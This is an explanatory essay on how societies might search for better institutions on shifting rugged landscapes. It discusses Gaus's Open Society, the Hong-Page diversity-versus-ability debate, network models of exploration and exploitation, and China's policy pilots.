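Suppose a society runs each of the ten domains by a market, a bureaucracy or a vote. It starts with the wrong institution in all ten and changes five to match its ideal. It then revises the ideal in *r* domains chosen at random, switching to either of the other two institutions with equal probability. On average, the five reforms leave the society 5 − 3*r*/4 domains closer to the new ideal than it would have been without them.

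| Domains revised | Average net progress from five reforms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −1 |

On average, the reforms lead away from the new ideal only if the revision changes seven or more of the ten domains. A society picked at random differs from the old ideal in between six and seven domains on average, so the new ideal would have to be less like the old one than a random society is. This supports the defenders of provisional ideals. Popper showed that progress can turn into regress, but this won't usually happen if revisions are modest.

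On a rugged landscape, a small change can move the ideal far away. For example, if one peak stands at 90 and a distant one at 89, a slight shift can swap their ranks. This is a serious problem only for people who insist on the very best. A society halfway to the first peak loses little by continuing to climb, even if that peak now stands at 89. Reformers who aim for a very good society, and change course only when another is much better, will turn around far less often.

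A revisable target also works better if some parts of it last. Suppose half the entries in the tables never change and the other half change at 10 per cent a year. In the first year, the map goes out of date as fast as it would if every entry changed at 5 per cent. After 50 years, however, its correlation with the current landscape is 0.50, compared with 0.08 if every entry changes. Protection from arbitrary arrest may be one of the lasting features, while the best way to license taxis probably isn't. An ideal limited to lasting features could guide reform for a long time, provided their value doesn't depend on the features that change.

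### Societies that produce their own change

In the decay example, change comes from outside at a steady rate. In *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), Gaus argued that free societies produce change themselves. Members of such a society share rules but not a single ultimate end, as the Niskanen Center's *Can open societies survive* explains. They are free to try different ways of living, and each new way creates openings for other ways.

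Gaus described this by calling diversity "autocatalytic", a term from chemistry for a reaction whose products speed it up, as Vallier (2022) explains in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*. The car, for instance, created work for mechanics, driving instructors and motel owners, whose services made new ways of living possible.

The book responds to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who strongly defended open societies but doubted that they could last. In a passage reprinted on the blog Cafe Hayek (2022), Gaus sets out three theses from Hayek's work: the Open Society conflicts with our deepest moral intuitions, we can't fully understand what its rules do or what justifies them, and it has "evolved beyond our governance". The third bears most directly on the search for better arrangements.

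Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, explains why it is hard to predict how a society will develop. People with very different aims act under the same rules and keep reacting to one another. When one person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same, small accidents can settle the outcome. For example, some fifteenth-century clocks ran anticlockwise, but once most people used clockwise ones, everyone had a reason to buy that kind. Forecasters would need to know the present state of society very precisely, along with the possible outcomes, the rules people follow and what they want. Gaus thinks these are too hard to measure and always changing. We may be able to predict a general pattern, such as high conflict, but not which particular conflicts will break out.

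He also questions whether a country can reform its institutions one block at a time. Each block may itself be complicated, and a society can try only a few variants, whereas natural selection can test a huge number. Blocks also tend to merge as people improve them. The first jet engine had one moving part, and current ones have more than 22,000 and depend on computer systems, special alloys and aviation regulators. If institutions develop the same way, *K* rises over time, so the landscape becomes more rugged as it moves.

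The decay example only changes the heights of known worlds, by replacing numbers in a table, but a new technology or way of life adds worlds that were never in the table. For example, nobody designing an ideal society in 1850 could have included the internet.

Gaus's argument is stronger against plans to steer a whole society towards a chosen state than against limited aims. He accepts that a government which cares only about how a minimum wage affects employment might learn enough to act sensibly, though studies disagree even about that effect. This becomes harder when the government also cares about prices, training and family life, because each correction has side effects that call for another.

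Gaus concludes that self-government works only within liberal moral rules that don't serve a single goal. *The open society and the future of political philosophy* objects that the reforms he recommends presuppose answers to the philosophical questions he wants to set aside. The objection is fair, since choosing or defending basic rules requires a standard for judging them, even in a society that isn't pursuing a final goal.

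### Which ways of searching survive?

A detailed plan for a distant society does worst, because its map is most out of date by the time the society arrives. Stopping at a good peak also fails, because the peak sinks and new routes open up. The fishing village with no rules was stuck at 60, because weighing the catch would have lowered its score to 55. Suppose cheap electronic scales now make the records so useful that crews hold back even without a formal limit, and the limit's contribution in that case rises from 80 to 98. This changes only one of the 12 numbers in the village's table, but weighing now raises the score to 61, adding fines raises it to 64, and adding the limit raises it to 90.

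A village that kept testing single changes would find this route without knowing where it led. A moving landscape can therefore help people who "just go up", but only if they keep testing changes after they seem to have reached the top. It can close routes as easily as it opens them, which supports Page's advice to act quickly.

Even on the simplest landscape, climbing fails if reform is too slow. When *K* = 0, features don't interact and there is always a single peak. Each feature has two numbers, one for each state, and it needs reform whenever new numbers make the other state better. If the numbers are spread evenly, about 2*qN*/3 features need reform each year. With 20 features and *q* at 5 per cent, a society needs about two reforms every three years to stay near the peak. With 100 features it needs more than three a year, and a parliament that manages only one will fall steadily behind.

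Reformers can move faster by changing several things at once, but only up to a point. Kauffman and Johnsen also let each species change 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 24 traits together. With weak coupling (*C* = 1), average fitness was highest at two or four simultaneous changes and fell beyond that. When coupling was stronger, making fewer changes at once generally worked best.

*Uncertainty, Difficulty, and Complexity* (Page, 2008) argues that institutions need different remedies for difficult and complex problems. They handle difficult problems by rewarding people for approaching them in different ways, and they cope with complexity by adjusting how strictly they select among alternatives and how much variation they allow. On a still landscape, a society could reduce variation once it had found a good arrangement, but on a moving one it has to keep supporting some experiments that fail, because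 it can't know which of today's poor alternatives will later lead to better ones.

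## Do people who see the problem differently find better societies?

A society that keeps testing changes needs people who think of different things to test. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model how such people solve problems together. Gaus used this model to argue that even someone devoted to a single ideal of justice should want to live among people with other ideals.

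Every problem solver in the model has an encoding, which is a way of describing the possible solutions, and a search rule, which determines which solutions to try next. The encoding determines which solutions look alike. Hong and Page call an encoding a "perspective", but it covers much less than a perspective in Gaus's sense, because everyone in their model agrees on each solution's score.

A solver gets stuck at any solution where their search rule finds nothing better. If a colleague with a different encoding or rule finds a better solution, the group moves there and continues. The group gets stuck only where every member is stuck.

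### One university, four ways to sort it

The university in Page's example can make each of its three decisions by a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a vote (D), so it has 27 possible arrangements. Under the arrangement DMB, professors vote on who teaches what, the job market sets salaries, and officials assign students to courses by fixed rules.

The scores below are invented. They reflect the assumption that mixtures usually work badly, because people carry habits from one institution into another, but that DMB is an exception.

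| Arrangement | Number of worlds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DMB (ideal) | 1 | 90 |
| MMM | 1 | 70 |
| BBB | 1 | 65 |
| DDD | 1 | 60 |
| Two decisions made the same way, one differently | 18 | 50 |
| Other worlds with all three decisions made differently | 5 | 40 |

Four people search for a better arrangement, and each sorts the 27 worlds differently. Ann treats two worlds as neighbours if they differ in one decision. Ben groups worlds by how many decisions officials make, so DDD and MMM are neighbours because officials make none in either. Cara groups them by how the university sets salaries, and Dev by how students get their places.

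| Member | Where this member gets stuck | Where the group gets stuck once this member joins |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | MMM, BBB, DDD, DMB | MMM, BBB, DDD, DMB |
| Ben | MMM, BBB, DMB, and six worlds tied at 50 | MMM, BBB, DMB |
| Cara | BBB, DDD, DMB | BBB, DMB |
| Dev | MMM, DDD, DMB | DMB |

Suppose the university starts at DDD. None of Ann, Cara and Dev can improve on it alone, and Ben alone gets only to MMM, which scores 70. Together they reach the ideal, because Ben moves the group to MMM and Cara sees that DMB has the same salary system. Page calls this kind of gain superadditivity in *Making the Difference*. It differs from the benefit of a varied portfolio, which here would be only the best of the four separate attempts, or 70.

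### Can diversity outweigh ability?

Hong and Page also asked whether a firm that tests 1,000 applicants for a hard job should hire the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. They proved a theorem about when the random group does better. It makes four assumptions about the pool of solvers:

- No solver ever ends up with a worse solution than the one they started from.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
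- At any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions there is, with probability one, some group size and some larger pool size for which a random group beats the best solvers in the pool. Suppose that a randomly drawn solver has at least a chance *m* of being able to improve on any given solution short of the best. The chance that all *n* members of a random group are stuck at that solution is then at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If *m* is 10 per cent and the group has 50 members, this limit is about half of 1 per cent, so a large enough random group almost always finds the best solution. But a large enough pool will contain many copies of the single best solver, which will fill the whole top group and all get stuck in the same places.

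Hong and Page's simulation placed 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had the same encoding but a different search rule of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one place ahead and moves if the value there is higher, then does the same four places ahead, then eleven, and repeats this until no step leads higher. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

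In one run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. Working as groups, the best ten scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. The table gives group scores averaged over 50 trials.

| Group size | Longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers | Random group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
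| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they added little to one another's work. The random group's lead shrank when groups had 20 members, because a larger group of top performers has more variety. The lead grew when there were more rules to draw from.

### What the critics found

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, because one solver might then move from *b* to *c* and another from *c* back to *b*, and the group would keep circling without improving.

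Adding a condition that rules out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson thought the repaired version had little content. Suppose there are only six solvers, one for each face of a die, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws pick the random group, which will include all six solvers except about once in 1,500 attempts. Another 10,000 throws pick the pool from which the best 50 are chosen. Number 1 will appear about 1,667 times in the pool, so the best 50 are all copies of number 1. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers working together with the best one working alone, and it doesn't apply to hiring, because a firm can't choose 50 employees from six applicants.

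This criticism is mostly right. Hong and Page had said that the top group consists of identical solvers only because they assumed a finite number of solutions, and that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar. But the theorem still doesn't show how large the groups must be or how much diversity is worth. It also doesn't explain the simulation. As Thompson notes, everyone in the simulation gets stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest is within reach of a single step. With steps of up to 20 places, the highest point is within reach on only about one random ring in a hundred, so the theorem's third assumption nearly always fails.

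Thompson also reproduced the simulation but disputed the cause of the result. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing rules position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) counted as completely different although they use the same steps. Groups that Thompson chose to be as diverse as possible on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

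Grim, Singer and colleagues answered this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) by choosing groups whose rules covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups clearly beat random ones, so variety does explain the result if variety is measured by what the members can reach. They also note that Page had already dealt with ties in a 2007 book, and that the economist Daniel Kuehn found the rest of Thompson's critique did little to undermine the way political theorists use the result.

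Their own objection matters more for the search for better societies. They first repeated the original experiment on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine. The random groups averaged 94.82 against 92.53 for the best solvers, and won 97.6 per cent of the time. But a solver who does well on one random ring is just lucky, and its rule is no better than any other on the next ring, whereas we expect an expert to do well on new problems of the same type.

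Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother. They gave random heights only to points some distance apart and joined them with straight slopes. Once these points were more than about four places apart on average, the best solvers won. Their lead was small but consistent, for example 0.760 to 0.756 at an average distance of six. On these rings, ability carried over between problems, and the same few step lengths kept appearing in the best rules. Nearly every top solver could take a step of 1, which climbs any slope, and a step of 12, which has the best chance of crossing a valley.

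Random groups again beat groups of top performers when the longest step was roughly three times the average distance between the random heights. They also did better when groups were larger, and when everyone searched at once and then restarted from the best point anyone had found. In many cases, groups that mixed top performers with random solvers beat both.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the simulation and another version of the model, and concluded that neither gives reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. The models do show that the best group need not consist of the best individuals, but they don't justify a general preference for varied groups over experts. The smooth rings are probably the better comparison for reforms close to present arrangements, where a country has plenty of relevant experience.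 That favours people with a good record, which nobody has for running a society that has never existed.

### The help that others can't give

Gaus accepts part of the result, which he calls the Fundamental Diversity Insight. He holds that people who share one perspective on justice are likely to get stuck at a poor local peak, and that people with other perspectives can help by redescribing the problem or predicting effects differently. Wiens thought that Gaus's conclusions about diversity hardly depended on rugged landscapes. Gaus disagreed, because nobody would need help getting unstuck on a landscape with one peak.

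The university example leaves out two difficulties that Gaus considers serious. First, it assumes that everyone knows the score of every world. At DDD, Ann alone has six neighbouring worlds. The four members together have 16, but each of the ten extra worlds differs from DDD in two or three decisions. MMM neighbours DDD in Ben's perspective, so Ann, who has always worked in a university where everyone votes on everything, would have to judge one where nobody votes on anything. Gaus calls this the Neighborhood Diversity Dilemma. Each new perspective adds worlds to the group's neighbourhood, but more and more of them are too distant for most members to judge reliably.

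The other difficulty is that people may disagree about what makes a society good. The perspectives most likely to contain something new are also the hardest to learn from, which Gaus calls the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. In his example, a radical atheist regards religion as a kind of dementia and a believer thinks the atheist is infected by evil, so neither will see any value in what the other finds.

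Suppose that a share *d* of another group's ideas is new to us, and that we can understand only a share 1 − *d* of those new ideas. The useful share is then *d*(1 − *d*). It is zero if the group is exactly like us or entirely unlike us, and greatest, at one quarter, if the group is halfway between. A society that wants to learn from its diversity therefore needs some people who are only moderately different from each other.

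### Four ways out

Page has proposed four ways for a group to judge ideas that are distant from most of its members.

An oracle is anything that reports how good a proposed solution is. Programmers and aircraft designers come close to having one, because they can run the program or test the wing. No society has an oracle for its institutions, and whether AI could become one depends on how well it can predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried.

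Another is to vote. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each person is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and judges independently, the majority of a large group is almost always right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. So if most people share a mistake about an unfamiliar society, adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose wrongly.

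Uninformed voters make a majority less accurate even if they are unbiased. Suppose 11 voters know the proposed arrangement well and are each right 80 per cent of the time, while the other 90 guess. The majority of all 101 is right about 75 per cent of the time, but a majority of the 11 alone would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

The group could also average its members' predictions. Let θ be the true value, *s*ᵢ the prediction of person *i*, and *c* the average of the *n* predictions. Then

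(*c* − θ)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − θ)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

The squared error of a group's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members' predictions minus the variance of those predictions. Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem, and it holds for any set of numbers.

| Predictions | Average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
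| 40, 70, 85 | 65 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 79, 85, 91 | 85 | 649 | 24 | 625 |

The first group is off by only 5 points because its members make different mistakes. The second group's members may have learned from the same theory, and averaging leaves the group off by 25 points. The identity guarantees that a group does at least as well as its average member, but that is a weak guarantee if every member is badly wrong. Nobody judging an untried society can find out which of the two groups they belong to.

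Page suggests giving more weight to people for whom the proposed society is less distant. This would help with the 11 informed voters, but not with an ideal that is distant from everybody. Averaging also needs a true value that everyone is trying to predict. The councillors of the town with two roads can average their forecasts of traffic. But if one of them scores the closure of River Road at 70 and another at 58 because they weigh green space differently, the average of 64 is a compromise rather than a better estimate.

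The last solution Page considers is that distance does not always make judgment harder. A television company has provisionally set a comedy in Boston and wants alternatives. Someone thinking in terms of maps suggests Providence, and someone going through an alphabetical list suggests Boulder. Boulder is far from Boston on the map, but the company can judge it as easily as Providence. Page contrasts this with genetics, where we may be able to predict the effect of changing one or two well-understood genes, but not of rewriting large parts of a genome. He agrees with Gaus that redesigning a society is more like rewriting a genome.

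That leaves Page's last way out useful for reforms that similar countries have already tried, though not for the ideals that Gaus attacks.

Page raises another problem for Gaus. A more rugged landscape requires larger jumps to escape local peaks, but it also makes the results of those jumps harder to predict. Computer programs that search such landscapes can widen or narrow the search to suit the terrain, but a society has no obvious signal for how far to look.

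The philosopher Ryan Muldoon suggests bargaining as a partial answer. Suppose one person wants to change institutions A and B, another A and C, and a third A and D. If they agree to make all these changes, society changes four institutions at once, although each person had to understand only two. This lets the group reach arrangements that none of its members could have reached alone. But nobody has considered how the four changes will work together, and on a rugged landscape the result could be worse than any of the three proposals.

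### Chains of communities

Gaus's own remedy is to connect people who can't learn from each other directly. He borrows the idea of a "republican community" from the philosopher Fred D'Agostino's work on science. Members of such a community share enough standards and problems to use each other's results, and the communities overlap. An evangelical Christian may have nothing to say to a radical atheist but may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. An idea can travel along this chain in either direction.

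If an idea passes from one group to another with probability 1 minus the gap between them, and the gap between atheists and evangelicals is 1, then no idea passes directly between them. If intermediate groups divide that gap into *k* equal links, an idea passes through all of them with probability (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ.

| People in between | Links | Chance that an idea gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
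| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 (Gaus's example) | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 10 | 35% |

The chance never rises above about 37 per cent, and most of the gain comes from adding the first person in between. In this simple model, a society that loses its moderates loses nearly all the benefit of its diversity, however many different views remain. The model also assumes that ideas pass between groups unchanged, but each group will probably reinterpret them.

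For this reason Gaus rejects the old proposal to deal with moral disagreement by letting like-minded people form separate communities with their own rules. Their members could live as they think right, but they would lose contact with the people most able to correct them. He prefers what the Ostroms called polycentrism, in which many networks of rules overlap. A professor may hold her students to strict standards of evidence, belong to a church where she doesn't apply those standards to the sermon, and share a rule against eating meat with some of her friends. She answers to different people for different rules and carries ideas from one group to another.

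People also try out new rules in these networks. University students in the 1960s adopted new rules about sex without waiting for the rest of the country to agree. Much of American society followed, while the old rules survived in many towns and rural areas.

### The Open Society

Gaus's Open Society allows such networks to form. D'Agostino (2018), in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, treats the Open Society's features as design principles, which many different sets of institutions could satisfy.

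The most basic principle is natural liberty, which permits whatever the rules do not prohibit. Gaus compares it with a principle that prohibits whatever the rules don't explicitly permit, and with one that requires people to justify anything new to others before they do it. Both alternatives would discourage experiments, because nobody can list in advance the activities that people will invent.

Jurisdictional rights, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of association and private property, give each person an area in which they can decide without asking anyone else. Wiens contrasts them with a society held together by bargains among religious groups over public money and committee seats. If a new religion arrives, every bargain may have to change, whereas under freedom of conscience the new believers get the same rights as everyone else. In the terms of the NK model, these rights lower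 *K* because each choice affects fewer of other people's choices.

Gaus also relies on markets, where people can trade without agreeing on why the goods are valuable, and on laws that give people with different perspectives a common definition of what is forbidden. His support for private property is the most disputed part of the list. He argues that collective ownership can't balance many different demands and tends to suppress experiments. But market socialists will reply that great private wealth also gives some people power over which experiments others can afford.

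### Rules that everyone can live with

People in one country can follow different rules about sex, but it is very hard to live with someone who has different rules about violence, property or honesty. Where people need a shared rule, Gaus uses the idea of a socially eligible set. The set contains each version of the rule that everyone, or nearly everyone, has good enough reason to accept rather than have no shared rule.

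Suppose three groups need a rule about crossing private land. The invented scores below show how much better or worse each group thinks each rule would be than having no shared rule.

| Rule | Landowners | Walkers | Herders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may cross without consent | 10 | −2 | −3 |
| Anyone may use marked paths | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Anyone may cross, except near houses | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Anyone may cross and graze animals | −5 | 3 | 10 |

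The eligible set contains the two rules in the middle. Neither is the landowners' or the herders' favourite, but every group prefers both to having no rule. Parliament can replace the marked paths with the broader right to cross, and the landowners will be worse off but will still have reason to obey.

People can also move within the set without legislation, by reinterpreting a vague rule. When Gaus was a boy, American parents could smack their children in a supermarket without anyone objecting, because the rule against violence towards children left open what counted as violence. People gradually read the rule more strictly, and smacking became a clear violation.

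D'Agostino worries that the eligible set may be empty. That will happen if enough people take what Gaus calls the optimizing stance and accept only the rule they think best. If the landowners did so, only the first rule would be left, and the walkers and herders would reject it. D'Agostino thinks this attitude is spreading, that people increasingly treat those with different ideals as unworthy of moral regard, and that nobody bargains with people they see that way.

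The number of groups matters as well as their attitude. Suppose a rule has 20 possible versions, and each group accepts any given version with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Groups | Average size of the eligible set if each accepts 50% | If each accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 7.0 |

Diversity that helps a society search can therefore leave it with no rules that everyone accepts, unless people are willing to compromise. People in real groups don't judge independently, and because they agree on matters such as murder and theft, they share more acceptable rules than the table suggests.

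Gaus replies that much of the hostility D'Agostino describes comes from politics. A vote imposes one result on everybody, so each side fears the other's victory and hopes to enforce its own view of justice after the next election. Outside politics, Republicans and Democrats share many rules about violence and property. Gaus's neighbourhood has about as many pickup trucks as hybrid cars, yet it has an active residents' organization. He admits that disagreement is deep on issues such as abortion, and he would let different regions decide those differently.

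He also accepts that some people will never endorse the basic rules of the Open Society, and that the others may have to protect themselves from what he calls "excluded perspectives". But he thinks people usually reject particular rules in particular networks rather than morality as a whole.

These replies show that political hostility can coexist with much everyday cooperation. They don't establish whether enough people will accept rules other than their favourites, which D'Agostino regards as an empirical question. Regional decisions also work only for people who can tolerate a different rule in the next state, and someone who believes that rule permits murder probably won't tolerate it.

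### Is the Open Society an ideal?

Wiens argues that Gaus has replaced other people's ideals with one of his own. Gaus considers only societies whose members disagree deeply and can't predict the effects of large reforms. Among these, he prefers the ones that accommodate the most diversity and let people hold one another to shared rules. He then argues that societies with natural liberty, jurisdictional rights and markets best meet these standards. In Wiens's view, Rawls and Nozick justified their ideals in the same way.

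Wiens anticipates the reply that the Open Society is a special peak from which people can explore all the others. But that would make it a peak on a different landscape, whose points are strategies for making moral progress, and Gaus would have to show that no other strategy is better.

Gaus replies that Wiens's definition makes ideals too easy to find. He claims only that several sets of institutions are good enough that nothing clearly beats them, not that one set is best. He also says that, unlike Rawls, he never sorts the perspectives inside the Open Society into reasonable and unreasonable ones.

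Gaus is right that the Open Society differs from the targets he criticizes. Nobody has to know what life in it will be like in fifty years, and a country can adopt one of its features, such as freedom of conscience, and benefit straight away. But his argument depends on a standard that some people reject, such as those who would give up experiments for the sake of a shared faith.

Wiens also asks what harm a particular country might suffer on the way to the Open Society, whose features interact as other institutions do. If a country opened its markets before it had secure property rights, a few well-connected people might acquire most of its wealth and then block the remaining reforms.

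## What can many separate social experiments teach?

If nobody can predict what a reform will do, a country can let one region try it first, or let several regions try different reforms and compare the results. A mistake then harms fewer people than it would nationwide. Philosophers have long defended such trials, though they expect to learn different things from them.

### Mill, Popper and Nozick

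In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living". He thought people differ too much for one way of life to suit everyone, and that they learn what suits them by trying things and watching others try. As Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni (2023) explain in *Moral Experiments*, Mill thought society could easily bear the inconvenience of experiments that mainly affect the experimenter, but his harm principle allows society to stop conduct that violates a definite obligation to someone else. For instance, a man may give away his savings to join a commune, but not if he has children to support.

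Karl Popper applied the idea to governments in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended piecemeal reform, in which a government picks an evil, changes the institution it holds responsible, watches what happens and corrects its mistakes. If a government rebuilds a whole society at once, so many things change together that nobody can tell which change caused which result. A modest reform can still cover a whole country, as a new tax or insurance scheme might.

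In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick leaves the experiments to private groups. His minimal state protects people's rights and otherwise lets them found communities with their own rules and join or leave communities as they choose. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, describes this state as a "meta-utopia", a setting where many attempts at utopia can coexist. Some communities could be socialist even though the state is not. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design the ideal pattern for a society, even if one existed. He relied instead on people leaving the communities that did not work.

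Popper expected experiments to expose mistakes in policy, and Nozick expected them to show which communities people want to stay in. Departures are an imperfect measure of a community's quality, though. People without savings may be unable to leave a bad community, and a good one may fail because its richest members move somewhere with lower taxes.

Experiments can also change what people value. The American philosopher John Dewey treated moral beliefs as hypotheses to test by acting on them. Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments* illustrates this with Elizabeth Anderson's account of the abolition of slavery in the British Empire. Before emancipation, many people assumed that freed slaves would work only enough to survive, largely because they believed Black people were naturally lazy. After emancipation, wages were enough to keep people working, which undermined both the forecast and the racist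 belief behind it.

### Should like-minded people live apart?

Nozick's framework would let people sort themselves by what they believe. In *Thinking Small about the Ideal Society*, Kogelmann argues for "living better by living more apart", starting from Rawls's idea of a well-ordered society. A large country whose citizens disagree about justice can't be well ordered in Rawls's original sense, but a community that admits only people who agree about justice can be.

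Gaus rejects such sorting because it cuts people off from those most able to correct them. Neighbouring communities would still need common rules, such as those for a shared river, and sorting gives them less practice in reaching agreement.

Isolation would be a serious loss, but Nozick's communities need not be isolated, since their members can hear about life elsewhere and copy it. However, a community that copies its neighbours too readily will soon stop being a separate experiment.

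### Exploring and exploiting

A searcher explores by trying an option of unknown value and exploits by using the best option it has found so far. Researchers who study organizations usually trace the distinction to a 1991 paper by James March. A society needs to do both, because it would stay on the first good peak it found if it only exploited, and would never benefit from its discoveries if it only explored.

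When several societies search at once, they often copy whichever is doing best. Suppose 20 provinces each reform their schools. A province that works alone has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a local peak with a score of 60, a 30 per cent chance of reaching one with a score of 75, and a 10 per cent chance of reaching the highest, with a score of 90. Early scores don't show which peak a province is climbing, and whatever works in one province works in the others.

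| Rule | Expected score of the best province | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 88 | 67.5 |
| Everyone copies the early leader, then they climb together | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Everyone climbs separately, then copies the best | 88 | 88 |

If 20 provinces climb separately, the chance that at least one reaches 90 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If everyone copies the early leader, the provinces make only one climb between them, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. If nobody ever copies, most provinces stay at 60 even though another has probably reached 90. In this example, Gaus is right that permanent isolation works badly, but early contact works just as badly.

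Copying late does best on both measures, but the table omits the harm to pupils in the weaker provinces, who spend their school years under worse arrangements while the search continues.

### Fast and slow networks

David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied this trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They placed 100 simulated agents on NK landscapes with 20 features, each interacting with five others. In each round, an agent copied the highest-scoring agent it was linked to if that agent was outscoring it. Otherwise it tried changing one feature and kept the change if its score rose.

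When every agent was linked to every other, the group improved quickly at first because each discovery spread to everyone at once. But the agents soon held the same solution and climbed the same hill. When the agents were arranged in a line and each saw only its immediate neighbours, a solution could take many rounds to travel from one end to the other. Meanwhile, different parts of the line explored different hills, and the group found better solutions in the long run.

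*When more of the same is better*, by Fontanari (2016), shows how group size affects this kind of search. At each step, an agent either changed a random feature or copied one feature from the best agent. On landscapes with 12 features and *K* = 3, with every agent copying half of the time, the search took the least total effort with about seven agents. Groups of 20 to 2,000 were easily trapped on a local peak, because copying the best agent kept bringing the others back to it. In these larger groups, the agents that copied least were the most likely to find the summit.

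Fontanari also tried mixing agents with different tendencies to copy. On this landscape, the mixed groups avoided the trap but did only slightly better than agents who searched alone, and a uniform group of the right size beat both. If this carries over to countries, a large federation needs some members that are slow to copy the leader, while imitation is less of a risk in a small one.

In some settings, cooperation doesn't help. Reia, Aquino and Fontanari (2019), in *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving*, compared imitation and two evolutionary methods with a blind search, in which each agent draws a new solution at random every time. On mildly rugged landscapes the blind search matched or beat the others, even when the agents had only a short time to find the best solution they could. But the comparison gives every trial the same weight,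 however bad the result. People have to live in each society that a government tries, so a method that draws half its trials from below the middle of the range would be intolerable.

### When people do the searching

Experiments with people gave a different result. For *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people looked for the best place to drill for oil on a hidden map. Players saw the results of the people they were linked to, and Mason and Watts varied the pattern of links. Groups did better when their networks spread information quickly.

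Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own. In every trial, the groups with inefficient networks found better solutions than the groups with efficient ones.

One explanation is that the effect of a network depends on how people learn from each other. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic simulated ten networks and reproduced both earlier results. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, slow networks are better if people copy the most successful person, because in a fast network they soon copy the same leader and stop searching. Fast networks are better if people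 adopt the most common solution among the others. A solution then needs some support before it spreads, so the group doesn't immediately copy the first person to do well.

What people share also matters. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, gave each of 16 simulated agents one of 100 skills. An agent could see the solutions next to its own, plus some more distant ones that matched its skill. It could copy a neighbour's solution, or collaborate by asking its neighbours what improvements they could see from its current solution. The paper averaged results over 1,000 runs.

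On rugged landscapes, when fully connected groups only copied, their best solution was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone. Groups that only collaborated found a better solution than the solo agents, but the average member gained less, because the others did not adopt the leader's discovery. A line of agents did better than a fully connected group when agents copied, but worse when they collaborated. Akçakır and colleagues got the benefits of both copying and collaboration by having highly connected agents collaborate first and copy later.

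Groups can also need different networks for gathering information and for finding solutions. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem. In clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also linked to one another, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories.

These results suggest that regions should share advice and evidence early but be slow to adopt the leading region's whole policy. Gaus defends applying such results from management or biology to politics, arguing that the logic of a problem can be similar across fields if the model keeps its essential features. Unlike governments, however, the simulated agents see one another's scores exactly.

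Suppose 20 provinces try 20 different reforms, all equally good, and luck shifts each province's measured result with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best result will be about 9 points above the mean. If the other provinces copy that reform, they will gain nothing, and the country will have given up 19 reforms that were just as good.

### China's policy pilots

China has run one of the largest programmes of policy experiments in history. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The experiments included trials of carbon trading (2011–2021) and insurance against agricultural catastrophes (2017–2021).

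A ministry usually publishes general guidelines and picks provinces, which then choose cities or counties to carry out the trial. If the ministry considers the trial a success, it holds up some sites as models and may adopt the policy nationally. If the trial fails, it stops expanding, but the government rarely cancels it openly.

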